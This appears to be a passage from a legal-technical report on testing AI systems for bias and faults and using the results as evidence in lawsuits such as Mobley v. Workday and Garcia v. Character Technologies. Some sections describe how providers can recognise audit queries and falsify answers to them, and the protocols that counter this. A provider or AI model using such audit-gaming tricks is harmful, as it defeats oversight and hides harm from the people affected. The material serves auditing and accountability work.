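where *t* is the original gap plus the error the tester will accept. If that error is 0.05, the increase in the example is about 0.79. It is larger than before because a representative sample uses some queries on people whose answers the provider has no reason to change.

These bounds describe the worst a provider could do, and few providers would gain from making a system as unfair as possible. Ordinary models are also less flexible than the theory assumes. Verma and colleagues found much smaller increases with logistic regression and a small neural network. On COMPAS data, logistic regression left very little room once the tester had more than about 50 queries. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues found that linear models left little room on their larger datasets, but the range for some tree-based models came close to 2.

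But Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues point out that a provider can overcome the limits of a simple model by overriding its answers to particular inputs. The provider could store the test queries with their original answers and use a new model for everything else. Repeating the old queries would then not reveal the change, so a retest needs new ones.

### Hiding which queries count

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a protocol, called R²esPIR, that prevents a provider from altering only the answers the tester will use.

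1. The tester and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the tester a cryptographic commitment, a digital seal that would expose any later change to the answers.
3. The tester chooses a random sample of the candidates and retrieves their answers by private information retrieval. For each answer, the tester sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the wanted position and 0 everywhere else. The provider's computer multiplies the stored answers by this list without decrypting it, and only the tester can read the result.
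4. The tester calculates the group gap from the sample.

The provider never learns which answers the tester retrieved. Each query takes about a millisecond for a small database and less than four seconds for one of 8 gibibytes.

In a simulation with COMPAS data, the provider tried to hide half of a racial gap of 0.164. In an ordinary test of 1,389 queries, it had to change 39 answers, and 50 check queries detected the changes 68% of the time. When the sample was hidden among 2,778 candidates, the provider changed 156 answers and the detection rate rose to 90%. Hiding the sample helped much less on a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up about 8% of the candidates, raising the detection rate only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

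The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. Detection depends on the share of answers changed, and because the candidate set was twice as large as the ordinary test, that share only doubled. It rose because the simulated provider wanted at least an 80% chance of passing, so it removed the whole gap to guard against an unlucky sample. If it had accepted a roughly even chance of passing and removed half the gap, it would have changed about 78 answers and faced the same 68% chance of detection as in the ordinary test.

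The protocol also requires the provider to agree on the candidates, answer every one and run the retrieval software. Godinot and colleagues assume a regulator that can require this, but a claimant who has not yet reached discovery cannot. Because the provider knows the candidate set, it could treat those queries fairly and others unfairly. The seal shows only that the answers did not change after the provider committed to them, so the tester still needs check queries to find out whether the answers came from the system that customers use.

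### Secret and declared testers

A declared tester may get permission, more queries and help with a protocol like this one, but the provider then knows when the test is happening and often which queries belong to it. A secret tester who uses the ordinary product sees what customers see, so the provider has no separate set of test answers to falsify.

Providers can still detect a secret test, because hundreds of applications that differ only in the name don't look like normal traffic, and platforms do ban test accounts. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, suggest dividing a test among many organisations, such as hospitals or employers. Each sends its own real cases and shares only the counts of favourable answers. The method assumes that the provider can't tell these queries from ordinary ones.

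This lets a participant working for the provider report made-up counts. In a simulation with 20 honest testers, adding two dishonest ones was enough to make an unfair model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore collect reports in rounds and give less weight to testers whose reports are inconsistent over time. With this defence, a very or moderately unfair model never passed, even when 49% of the testers were dishonest. Biswas and colleagues assume that the dishonest testers do not coordinate, which might be optimistic if the same provider recruited them all.

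A tester who can query the system both secretly and openly can compare its answers to the same queries. A large difference needs an explanation, but it does not prove cheating, since the two interfaces may run different versions or settings.

### Why a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one

A provider often has a reason to hide a fault but almost never to fake one. If a sound test finds a fault, the provider can hardly dismiss the result by saying it could recognise the test, because recognising it would normally have made the results look better. If the test finds no fault, there may be none, but the sample may also have missed one, or the provider may have hidden it.

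A made-up example shows how much difference it makes when providers hide faults. Suppose half of all screening systems are faulty, and that when providers don't interfere, a test finds a fault in 90% of the faulty systems and wrongly reports one in 5% of the sound ones. Now suppose half of the providers with faulty systems recognise the test and hide the fault completely.

| Test result | Chance the system is faulty if nobody hides faults | Chance if half of the faulty systems' providers hide them |
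|---|---|---|
| Failed | 95% | 90% |
| Passed | 10% | 37% |

A passed test is much less reassuring if the provider could have hidden faults from it, but a failed test is still almost as strong evidence of a fault. A provider that relies on a passed test should therefore be able to say whether it knew about the test in advance, who chose the queries, and whether the system has changed since.

After a failed test, a provider can also correct the system's answers to the published queries without fixing the underlying fault. Testers can guard against this by keeping dated records of the original answers and holding back some queries for a retest.

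## From a test result to one person's injury

A failed test is evidence about a system, but courts award damages for what happened to a person. A claimant who relies on the test generally has to establish three facts:

1. The system has a fault that can cause this kind of harm.
2. The version that handled the claimant's case had the fault.
3. The claimant would not have suffered the harm without it.

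A test of today's product directly shows only that the fault exists today.

Courts have long dealt with the same gap in lawsuits over toxic substances. They ask whether a substance can cause a disease (general causation) and whether it caused this plaintiff's disease (individual causation). *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for federal judges, explains that population studies can support a finding of general causation. Epidemiology doesn't address individual causation, so courts have had to work out their own reasoning about it. The manual's latest edition, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), has a separate guide to exposure, meaning how much of the substance reached the body. For an AI system, the counterpart of exposure is the version the person used and its settings.

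In a suit over sudden acceleration in Ford cars, the plaintiffs' experts described plausible weaknesses in the electronic throttle but had not inspected the plaintiffs' own cars. Ford won summary judgment on the claims that depended on this evidence because nothing tied the weaknesses to those cars, according to Midpage's case summary, *Johnson v. Ford Motor Co*.

### Comparing a fault with an innocent explanation

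The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two explanations:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the fault is the explanation) / (probability of the evidence if the innocent explanation is true)

Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely under both explanations, so it favours neither. On one reading of *Twombly*, the telephone companies' parallel conduct was about as likely if each was acting in its own interest as if they had conspired. Judges don't calculate such ratios, and the Supreme Court has never told them to, but the arithmetic helps show what makes an alternative explanation "obvious".

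The ratio is only half of the calculation. The other half is how likely the fault seemed beforehand:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one screening system in ten has a certain fault, so the odds start at 1 to 9. Evidence that is 3 times as likely if the system has the fault as if it doesn't raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Evidence that is 60 times as likely raises them to 60 to 9, or 87%. A judge who uses "judicial experience and common sense" to call an innocent explanation obvious is partly choosing the starting odds, so two judges could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether the claim is plausible. Under *Twombly*, a claim can be plausible without being probable, so even 25% might be enough.

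The same evidence can have different likelihood ratios for different questions. If 60% of automated rejections arrive within four minutes of the application and only 1% of human ones do, a rejection that fast has a ratio of 60 in favour of an automated decision. But a sound system rejects people just as fast as a faulty one, so the speed is no evidence of a fault.

A device's own log can decide a case for either side. *Coates v. Ford Motor Co* (2025), in the District Court of the Virgin Islands, concerned a claim that a car's airbags had deployed spontaneously. The court explained that the car's recorder usually resolves such disputes. A recorded command to deploy at the moment of impact would all but rule out spontaneous deployment, while a record showing no command would make a defect or other malfunction quite likely. In this case, the recorder had stored no data about the crash.

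### The probability of causation

Once a tester has measured how much a fault raises the rate of harm, a simple formula estimates the chance that it caused one person's harm. Let RR be the rate of harm with the fault divided by the rate without it. Then

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose a faulty benefits system wrongly refuses 6% of eligible applicants, and a corrected version refuses 2%. The relative risk is 3, so the probability that the fault caused a particular applicant's refusal is 2/3, or about 67%. Out of 1,000 eligible applicants, the faulty system refuses 60. The corrected version would have refused about 20 of them anyway, so the fault caused about 40 refusals, but the rates don't show which ones.

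In most civil cases the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. The formula gives more than 50% exactly when RR is above 2, so some American courts accept a ratio above 2 as enough evidence of individual causation to go to a jury, and some require one. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's list of rulings, includes a 2001 ruling in which a New York federal court required a ratio above 2. The next year, a New Jersey federal court wrote that a ratio of 2 was "not so much a password" as one piece of evidence among others. The UK Supreme Court discussed a similar "doubles-the-risk" test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*. According to Laleng and Feeny's *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2021), the judges disagreed about the test and their comments were not binding, so lawyers still cite it.

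The estimate also has a margin of error. If a tester sent 1,000 applications to each version and got 60 and 20 refusals, the 95% interval would run from about 1.8 to 4.9 for RR and from 45% to 80% for the probability of causation. At the same refusal rates, the tester would need about 1,500 applications per version to bring the lower limit for RR above 2. More queries would narrow the interval around 67%, but they would not bring the probability for any one person closer to certainty.

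The formula depends on several assumptions, which Green and colleagues set out for diseases. They carry over to AI systems with small changes.

- The fault must be the real cause of the difference in rates. Testers have an advantage here, because they can send identical inputs to both versions, while epidemiologists usually have to compare different people.
- The claimant must resemble the test cases. An average ratio of 1.5 could come from a ratio of 5 in a tenth of the population and 1.1 in everyone else. The probability of causation would be 80% for the small group and 9% for the rest.
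- The harm must be one that would never have happened otherwise. If the fault only closed an account in March that a sound system would have closed in June, the formula understates how often the fault played a part.
- The fault must act independently of other causes. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 to 60. A fault in reading scanned documents might similarly do most of its damage to people whose names the system also handles badly.
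- The fault must not protect anyone. If it also causes the system to approve some people whom a sound version would refuse, the totals hide part of the harm.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess share of cases as the probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers, describes that share as a lower bound on the probability, provided the person is typical of those studied. A risk ratio below 2 therefore does not prove that the fault probably did no harm.

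The earlier example of 400 paired applications shows why. The system rejected 240 applications under the second group's name and 200 under the first group's. RR is 1.2, so by the formula, the name caused 17% of the 240 rejections. But in 60 pairs only the first group's version passed. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, the name caused 60 of the 240 rejections, or 25%. The formula gives a lower figure because the second group's name helped in 20 other pairs.

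Both figures are far below 50%, even though the gap between the groups was ten percentage points. In An and colleagues' résumé experiment, Black men's 1.4-point disadvantage gives an RR for rejection of about 1.02 and a probability of causation of around 2%. Someone could prove beyond reasonable doubt that such a system was biased and still be unable to show that any particular applicant was probably rejected because of the bias.

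Green and colleagues note that critics object to this all-or-nothing result. A company whose product slightly more than doubles a risk may have to pay for every case, including those the product did not cause. At a ratio of 1.9, the company may pay nothing, although its product caused about 47% of the cases. Some have proposed damages in proportion to the probability that the product caused the injury, but as of 2011 courts had not adopted this for toxic substances.

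The probability of causation also depends on what the faulty system is compared with. Binkyte and colleagues propose asking whether the outcome would have changed if nobody had used the algorithm. If human officials wrongly refused 5% of eligible applicants, comparing the benefits system with them instead of the corrected version would lower its RR from 3 to 1.2 and the probability of causation from 67% to 17%. A provider would therefore prefer the human comparison. The corrected version seems the better comparison when the product is alleged to be defective, but outsiders seldom have one to test. They may have to use an earlier release or a competitor's product.

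### What the claimant has and what only the provider has

A claimant's own records can raise the probability of causation by ruling out innocent causes. Suppose half of the 20 refusals that would have happened anyway were due to unreadable scans. A claimant who kept a clear copy of the submitted file can exclude that explanation. For applicants with readable scans, the fault accounts for 40 of 50 refusals, or 80%. In a medical example from Green and colleagues, excluding a genetic cause of half the background cases lowers the ratio needed from 2 to 1.5. Lawyers call this method differential diagnosis, though "differential etiology" is more accurate. The method works only if the fault can cause the harm and most of the competing causes are known.

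| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript or screenshots | Claimant | The visible conversation, including any harmful answer |
| Copy of the application | Claimant | The input for a retest, and the absence of some innocent causes |
| Rejection message and timestamp | Claimant | The date of the decision, and perhaps that it was automated |
| Request log | Provider | The full input the model received, including hidden instructions |
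| Model version and settings | Provider | Whether the system had the fault at the time |
| Record of human review | Provider or employer | Whether a person made or changed the decision |
| Other users' results | Provider | The rate of harm in real use |

The date on a rejection message or transcript helps identify the model version, but only if the provider kept a record of what it was running that day. Cen and colleagues point out that a provider may since have updated or withdrawn the model. In one Canadian immigration case, the authorities deleted the relevant spreadsheets daily. An employer may also have bought its screening system from another company. If that company is not a party to the lawsuit, it has stronger protection against demands for evidence.

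Randomness in an AI system's answers makes it harder to reproduce the one the claimant received. If a fault appears in 5% of answers to a prompt, there is a 36% chance that it will not appear in 20 repetitions. A provider that reruns a disputed conversation a few times without getting the same answer has therefore not shown that the transcript is false.

With the right version and settings, though, a tester can submit the claimant's own file many times, with and without the detail that triggers the fault. An epidemiologist can't rerun a patient's life without asbestos. If the system refused the file 70% of the time with that detail and 10% without it, RR for that file would be 7 and the probability of causation about 86%, whether or not the claimant resembled anyone else.

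### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

A claimant who cannot identify the fault may still be able to argue that a sound product would not have behaved as this one did. In negligence cases, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily would not happen without it. The counterpart in product liability is the malfunction doctrine, which allows a plaintiff to use circumstantial evidence to support an inference of a defect, as Beglinger (2019) explains in discussing a patient's suit against the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot. The plaintiff usually also has to exclude other likely causes, such as misuse.

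A similar argument survived a motion for summary judgment in a case about car software. Ida St. John, 83, was hurt when her 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Georgia in 2009. She testified that the car accelerated by itself and the brakes did not stop it. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. According to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration* (2013), the court held that Georgia law did not require her side to identify one precise defect when the evidence showed a malfunction and the car could not record such failures.

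The judge let the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims go to trial but threw out the manufacturing-defect and negligence claims, Claims Journal (2013) reported. He also excluded testimony about a specific software bug because the experts could have tested for it but had not. The ruling came after extensive expert discovery, so it is of limited help to someone whose complaint is still being challenged. Inferring that a software fault caused a particular accident can also lead to the wrong conclusion. A critic in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) found an expert's theory that a software malfunction had caused an unintended-acceleration accident "not credible".

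The case for applying these rules to AI is that they were made for products whose workings the injured person could not see. According to Lawfare, Justice Roger Traynor, an early advocate of strict product liability, observed that manufacturing processes were "frequently valuable secrets" and usually inaccessible to the public. *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (2025) goes further, proposing that courts presume a malfunction whenever an advanced, opaque AI system makes consequential decisions about people. The provider could rebut the presumption by explaining the decision. The European Union's new product liability rules also include presumptions that favour claimants.

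The main objection is that an AI system can cause harm while working as intended. In *Black v. DJO Global* (2021), the Idaho Supreme Court refused to apply the malfunction doctrine to a known risk that existed even when the product worked properly, according to JD Supra's *A Bridge Too Far*. A provider that warns users about occasional mistakes could argue that any given mistake is such a risk.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raises a related problem in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (The ALI Adviser, 2026). The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag that deploys according to its specifications has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. But developers set goals such as "do not crash" for AI safety measures,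 so every crash counts as a malfunction, however carefully they designed the system. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would ask instead whether the system was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

Scholars also disagree about how much help claimants need. Many have concluded that proving negligence or a defect in an opaque AI system will ordinarily be infeasible, according to another abstract by Geistfeld, reposted on LexBlog. Henderson (2026) replies in *Rethinking Robot Liability* that ordinary negligence and product liability rules are flexible and have often coped with new technologies.

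The likelihood ratio suggests that the malfunction doctrine can apply to some AI systems whose outputs vary by design, but that the inference of a defect is weak when sound systems often make the same error. A sound toaster almost never catches fire, so one fire is strong evidence of a defect. One wrongful refusal by the benefits system has a ratio of only 3, because even the corrected version makes the same mistake in 2% of cases. The inference is much stronger for something like the suicide plan that ChatGPT wrote for an account registered to a 13-year-old, if well-designed chatbots almost never do that. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes would hardly lead a parent to expect such a plan.

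For ordinary errors, the claimant needs to know how often the suspect system makes them and how often a sound system does. Outside testers can measure the suspect system's error rate if they can query it. They can estimate a sound system's rate by testing competing products, as CCDH and CNN did when they gave ten chatbots the same kinds of requests for help with violence.

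## How courts have treated outside evidence of AI faults

Few claimants have gone to court with a controlled test of an AI system. Most have relied on records of what happened to them, surveys, saved conversations, or text that a model had copied. Judges have often accepted such evidence as enough to begin discovery, though the same facts can support one legal claim and not another.

### A hundred rejections

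Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications, in February 2023. He knew his own qualifications and rejections, but not how the software had treated other applicants. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. She found that his own experience did not show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", as quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

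The judge let the plaintiff amend his complaint. He now alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that employers had rejected him every time. One job closely matched the work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard as a contractor. He said he had applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also alleged that Workday's tools relied on biased training data, and cited research on biased algorithms and a hiring tool that Amazon had abandoned because it disadvantaged women.

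This time Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. Her reasoning in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) covered three elements.

1. **A specific practice.** Mobley had identified the use of Workday's tools to screen applicants. Employers could adjust the tools, but rejections across many industries made a common discriminatory component plausible.
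2. **A disparity.** Lin compared Mobley's record to that of more than 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics who had all failed at one employer.
3. **Causation.** The number and timing of the rejections, together with the alleged bias in the training data, made it plausible that the tools had rejected him for something other than his qualifications.

She found that *Liu v. Uber* (2021) was different because the driver in that case had alleged only his own termination. The judge there had refused to infer a disparity "from a single data point".

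Lin's comparison was generous to Mobley because his applications, unlike those of a hundred different people, all had the same work history behind them. Anything in that history that the software screened against could have caused all his rejections. The record also lacks a comparison with other applicants. If qualified applicants passed screening only 2% of the time, and each result were independent, someone who applied 100 times would have a 13% chance of never passing. At 5%, the chance would be 0.6%. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is evidence of automation but not of bias. Much therefore depended on the allegations about training data, which Lin had to take as true.

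Lin ruled that the same facts were not enough to support Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because a company can know that its tool has unequal effects without intending them. She dismissed those claims but said Mobley could ask to restore them if discovery revealed evidence of intent. She also rejected Workday's argument that a software vendor could not be liable, holding that Mobley had plausibly described the company as an agent to which employers had delegated part of their hiring.

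In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim against Workday. She described the company's AI recommendation system as a unified policy, but the bar for this preliminary step was low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In July she included applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

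The case has since survived further challenges. HR Dive reported that Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July 2026 that she had refused to let the company appeal that question immediately. In June she also allowed claims under California law, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim because the plaintiff did not have permission to add it.

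On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify the proposed classes. Workday said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the people in that group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The class-action hearing is set for March 2027, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Columbus' BIN 1230.

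Discovery has not easily supplied the missing comparison. Cen and colleagues describe what happened when the plaintiffs asked for evidence about a tool called Candidate Skills Match:

- Workday said it had no data from bias evaluations because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The court accepted this, although Workday's own fact sheet said the company had tested the tool statistically for bias.
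- Workday withheld internal audits as confidential legal work, and the court asked for further argument.
- Workday said the records of who had applied and advanced belonged to its customers. The customers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers held the records.
- Workday agreed to hand over training data for a related model, which would show what that model had learned from but not whom the tool had rejected.

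### Surveys, screening reports and a second application

Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn had better evidence of a group difference when they sued the insurer State Farm. The two Black homeowners alleged that its automated tools subjected Black customers' claims to extra scrutiny. They cited a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm policyholders, in which white claimants were nearly a third more likely to have their claims processed within a month and Black claimants were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork.

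In September 2023 a federal court in Illinois held that the policyholders' allegations plausibly showed a disparity, a specific policy and a causal link. It let one claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed and dismissed two under other provisions. The policyholders had a survey comparing two groups, which Mobley did not, but they could not see which tools had handled their claims, so the differences could have come from the software, from employees or from the kinds of claims people made.

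State Farm has used that uncertainty to resist a class action. It acknowledges using almost two dozen automated tools, but says employees handle each claim individually. It relies on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that people affected by many managers' separate decisions did not have enough in common to sue as a class. The first phase of discovery produced about 14,700 pages but no data on individual claims. State Farm then asked to go straight to class certification. The court hearing the case refused in June 2025 and ordered more discovery, which was still under way when Cen and colleagues wrote.

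A claimant can also get through these early stages and still lose. Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail failed a screening by CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's tenant-screening tool, because of a minor shoplifting charge that had already been dropped. Arroyo and a fair-housing group sued in 2018, and part of the case survived summary judgment and went to a ten-day trial. The trial judge rejected the discrimination claims in 2023. A federal appeals court affirmed in 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown a close enough causal link between CoreLogic and the refusal of housing.

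Discovery in that case produced the tool's settings and overall flagging rates, but not its source code or a racial breakdown of the people it flagged. Cen and colleagues explain that CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants who matched a criminal record, so no court order could have produced flagging rates by race for all applicants. The landlord had also configured the tool to show its leasing staff only that a record existed, not the record itself, so it is hard to see what judgment they could exercise.

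The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had much simpler evidence. A rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. This paired test had only one pair, but it pointed directly to age, and the same input would probably give the same result again because the company had programmed its software to reject older applicants. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023, so no judge ruled on whether the test alone would have been enough.

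### Whether algorithms make disparities easier to prove

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law works better for algorithms than for the human decision-makers it was written for. They give three reasons. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so a difference between groups is easier to measure. Its results can be reproduced, so a claimant can test an alternative that excludes fewer people. And it is "flat", meaning that it is one process rather than a mixture of stated criteria, habits, moods and unconscious bias. The class action in *Wal-Mart* failed because thousands of managers had made separate decisions, but Lin could describe Workday's software as a unified policy.

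In their view, it also does not matter that nobody can see inside the model. People's minds are opaque too, and a disparate impact claim starts with outcomes rather than reasons. Once the claimant has shown a disparity, the employer must justify the practice as a business necessity, which may be difficult if it cannot explain its model.

Other scholars have been more pessimistic. Pauline Kim (2017) argued that the doctrine was "a poor fit" for algorithmic employment decisions because its elements do not match how such systems work. Ifeoma Ajunwa (2021) argued that opacity and trade secrecy hinder claimants. Kim and Eisler reply that the law is sound but claimants lack information, since applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them and rarely have other people's results. They would let testers sue over algorithms, as the Supreme Court has allowed in housing cases since 1982,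 and would require employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by group.

The argument is strongest on measurement. Queries are enough to estimate a gap between groups, whatever the model's inner workings, but the claimant must be allowed to run the model on a dataset. The products in these lawsuits also look less uniform than the theory suggests. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. The State Farm dispute is about how software and human judgment interact. Lin's description of a unified policy came at a preliminary stage, and Workday is now challenging it.

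The federal government is withdrawing from these cases. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion questioning whether disparate impact liability under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, is constitutional. Kim and Eisler read it as a sign that the administration will no longer pursue such claims, but note that a later administration could reverse it. Courts are not bound by the opinion, and private claimants can still sue. Mobley's age and disability claims and the State Farm case also rest on other statutes. But defendants can use the opinion's constitutional argument, and claimants have lost potential support from the Commission, which had backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to dismiss his case.

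### A 90% error rate in health insurance

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families of elderly patients alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had cut short the patients' care after hospital stays. The algorithm estimated how long a patient would need care, and the families said UnitedHealth disciplined employees who departed from its estimates. Patients who asked for their reports were allegedly told that the information was proprietary. The families' outside evidence was the coverage denials, the doctors' recommendations and the insurance documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

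The plaintiffs also alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of about 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They said only 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If UnitedHealth denied 10,000 claims, at those rates patients would appeal 20 denials and win 18. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the other 9,980 denials would remain unexamined, so the overall share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

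The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Patients with the strongest cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 90% too high for the rest, but it could also be too low, because others with good cases may be too ill to appeal or may die before a decision. A reversal may also rest on medical records the insurer did not have at first, so it does not always mean the algorithm was wrong.

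Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of appealed denials from 2014 to 2016, before the denials in this lawsuit, according to a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general. That rate covers all kinds of care, so the comparison with the figure above is rough, but it shows that reversal rates this high can occur without a faulty algorithm.

An audit of Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, provides much better evidence of an error rate than appeals alone could, because it was not limited to people who had appealed. For nearly two years, the system had accused people of fraud without any human involvement. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud. No individual claimant could have carried out such a review. A federal appeals court relied on the figure in 2019 when it considered whether the system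 had denied people due process.

The families in *Lokken* could continue their lawsuit without an exact error rate. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. If UnitedHealth had promised that a physician would decide and used an algorithm instead, it could have broken its contract even if the algorithm was accurate.

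UnitedHealth says the nH Predict algorithm was only a guide. The company asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the algorithm had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. A magistrate judge refused in September 2025, noting that the company had resisted discovery throughout the case. According to Cen and colleagues, the families have won access to documents about the algorithm's design and use, but not its source code, data or rules.

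### Conversations with chatbots

A saved conversation can be direct evidence of what a chatbot told someone. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. She had records of his conversations, including sexual exchanges and discussions of suicide, but not the model, the company's internal tests or records of other children's use.

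In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies and Google over her son's death proceed. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The chat transcripts made it plausible that the app was connected to the boy's death, but they could not show how often the app behaved this way or what a safer design would have changed. Those questions never reached trial because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

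Similar suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents claimants, announced three more in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say the conversations persuaded him that life was suffering. They also say the police found no family or emotional cause. If so, that helps rule out other explanations, which a transcript alone cannot do. The lawyers expect the cases to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. California's state courts have their own pleading rules, so a ruling there would not directly show what the federal plausibility standard requires.

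An earlier case against TikTok shows that a court can dismiss a complaint before considering the evidence. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died in 2021 after attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. A federal court dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeals court revived it in 2024, reasoning that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. Cen and colleagues point out that courts had decided such cases on a general description of recommendation systems, without examining how any particular system selected videos for a user. Anderson's mother may still need evidence of how TikTok's system selected videos for her daughter to show that the recommendations contributed to the death.

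### Copied text and missing copies

Copyright claimants have an advantage over most other claimants because, if a model reproduces a long passage from an article, they can compare the output word for word with the original. If they have no such output, a court may dismiss the case because it finds that they have suffered no concrete injury and so lack standing, or that they have an injury but their facts do not make the defendant's liability plausible.

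| Case | What the claimants could show | Early ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times v. Microsoft* | Many near-verbatim copies of the newspaper's articles | Main claims proceeded, including one that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to copying by users |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | No output that resembled the authors' books | Claim about outputs dismissed as implausible; claim about training proceeded |
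| *Raw Story v. OpenAI* | No copied articles | Dismissed for lack of standing |
| *The Intercept v. OpenAI* | Signs that OpenAI's software had removed copyright information | Standing accepted; one claim against OpenAI proceeded, and those against Microsoft were dismissed |
| *Doe v. GitHub* | At first, no copies of the programmers' own code; later, some close matches | No standing for damages at first; later allowed for those with examples, but the claims about removed copyright information failed |

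The New York Times prompted OpenAI's models with parts of its own articles and recorded how the models continued them. OpenAI objected that getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The results were still enough to show that the models could reproduce the articles, though the number of attempts would matter a great deal in estimating how often ordinary users receive copied text. In April 2025 the judge found it plausible that users had obtained infringing copies.

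*Raw Story* and *The Intercept* both concerned the removal of information such as authors' names and copyright notices from articles used to train ChatGPT. In *Raw Story* (2024), Judge Colleen McMahon held that the removal caused no concrete injury if nobody had received a copy, and thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce one of the publisher's articles. Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same court, decided that the removal itself was enough like ordinary copyright infringement to give The Intercept standing. He also found the alleged removal plausible, because OpenAI had disclosed using text-extraction programs that leave this information out. A claimant who can't show that a system reproduced their work may therefore be able to rely on the company's technical publications.

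In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code. After the judge found that they had not shown Copilot reproducing their own code, some of them produced examples. The judge considered identical copies necessary for the claims about removed copyright information, and these examples were not identical to the originals. The programmers also cited research on how models memorise code, but the judge noted that the copying in that research occurred mainly when the prompt contained long excerpts from the original. A separate claim for breach of open-source licences survived. The programmers appealed the ruling on identical copies.

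The Times began discovery before the judge ruled on the motion to dismiss, but progress was slow. In November 2024, after its lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided, their programs and results were erased. OpenAI blamed the way the computers had been used. It recovered much of the data, but without the file structure that made it useful. In December 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which could show what ordinary users received.

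In *Kadrey*, Meta won a ruling in June 2025 that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. The judge said that claimants with better evidence of harm to their market might win. Cen and colleagues report that later searches found direct evidence of downloads from a pirate library, which Meta had denied, and that the plaintiffs learned of an important internal database only because a document Meta had handed over linked to it. This later evidence concerned how Meta acquired the books, so it might not have changed the ruling on market harm, but it shows that even discovery can miss important records.

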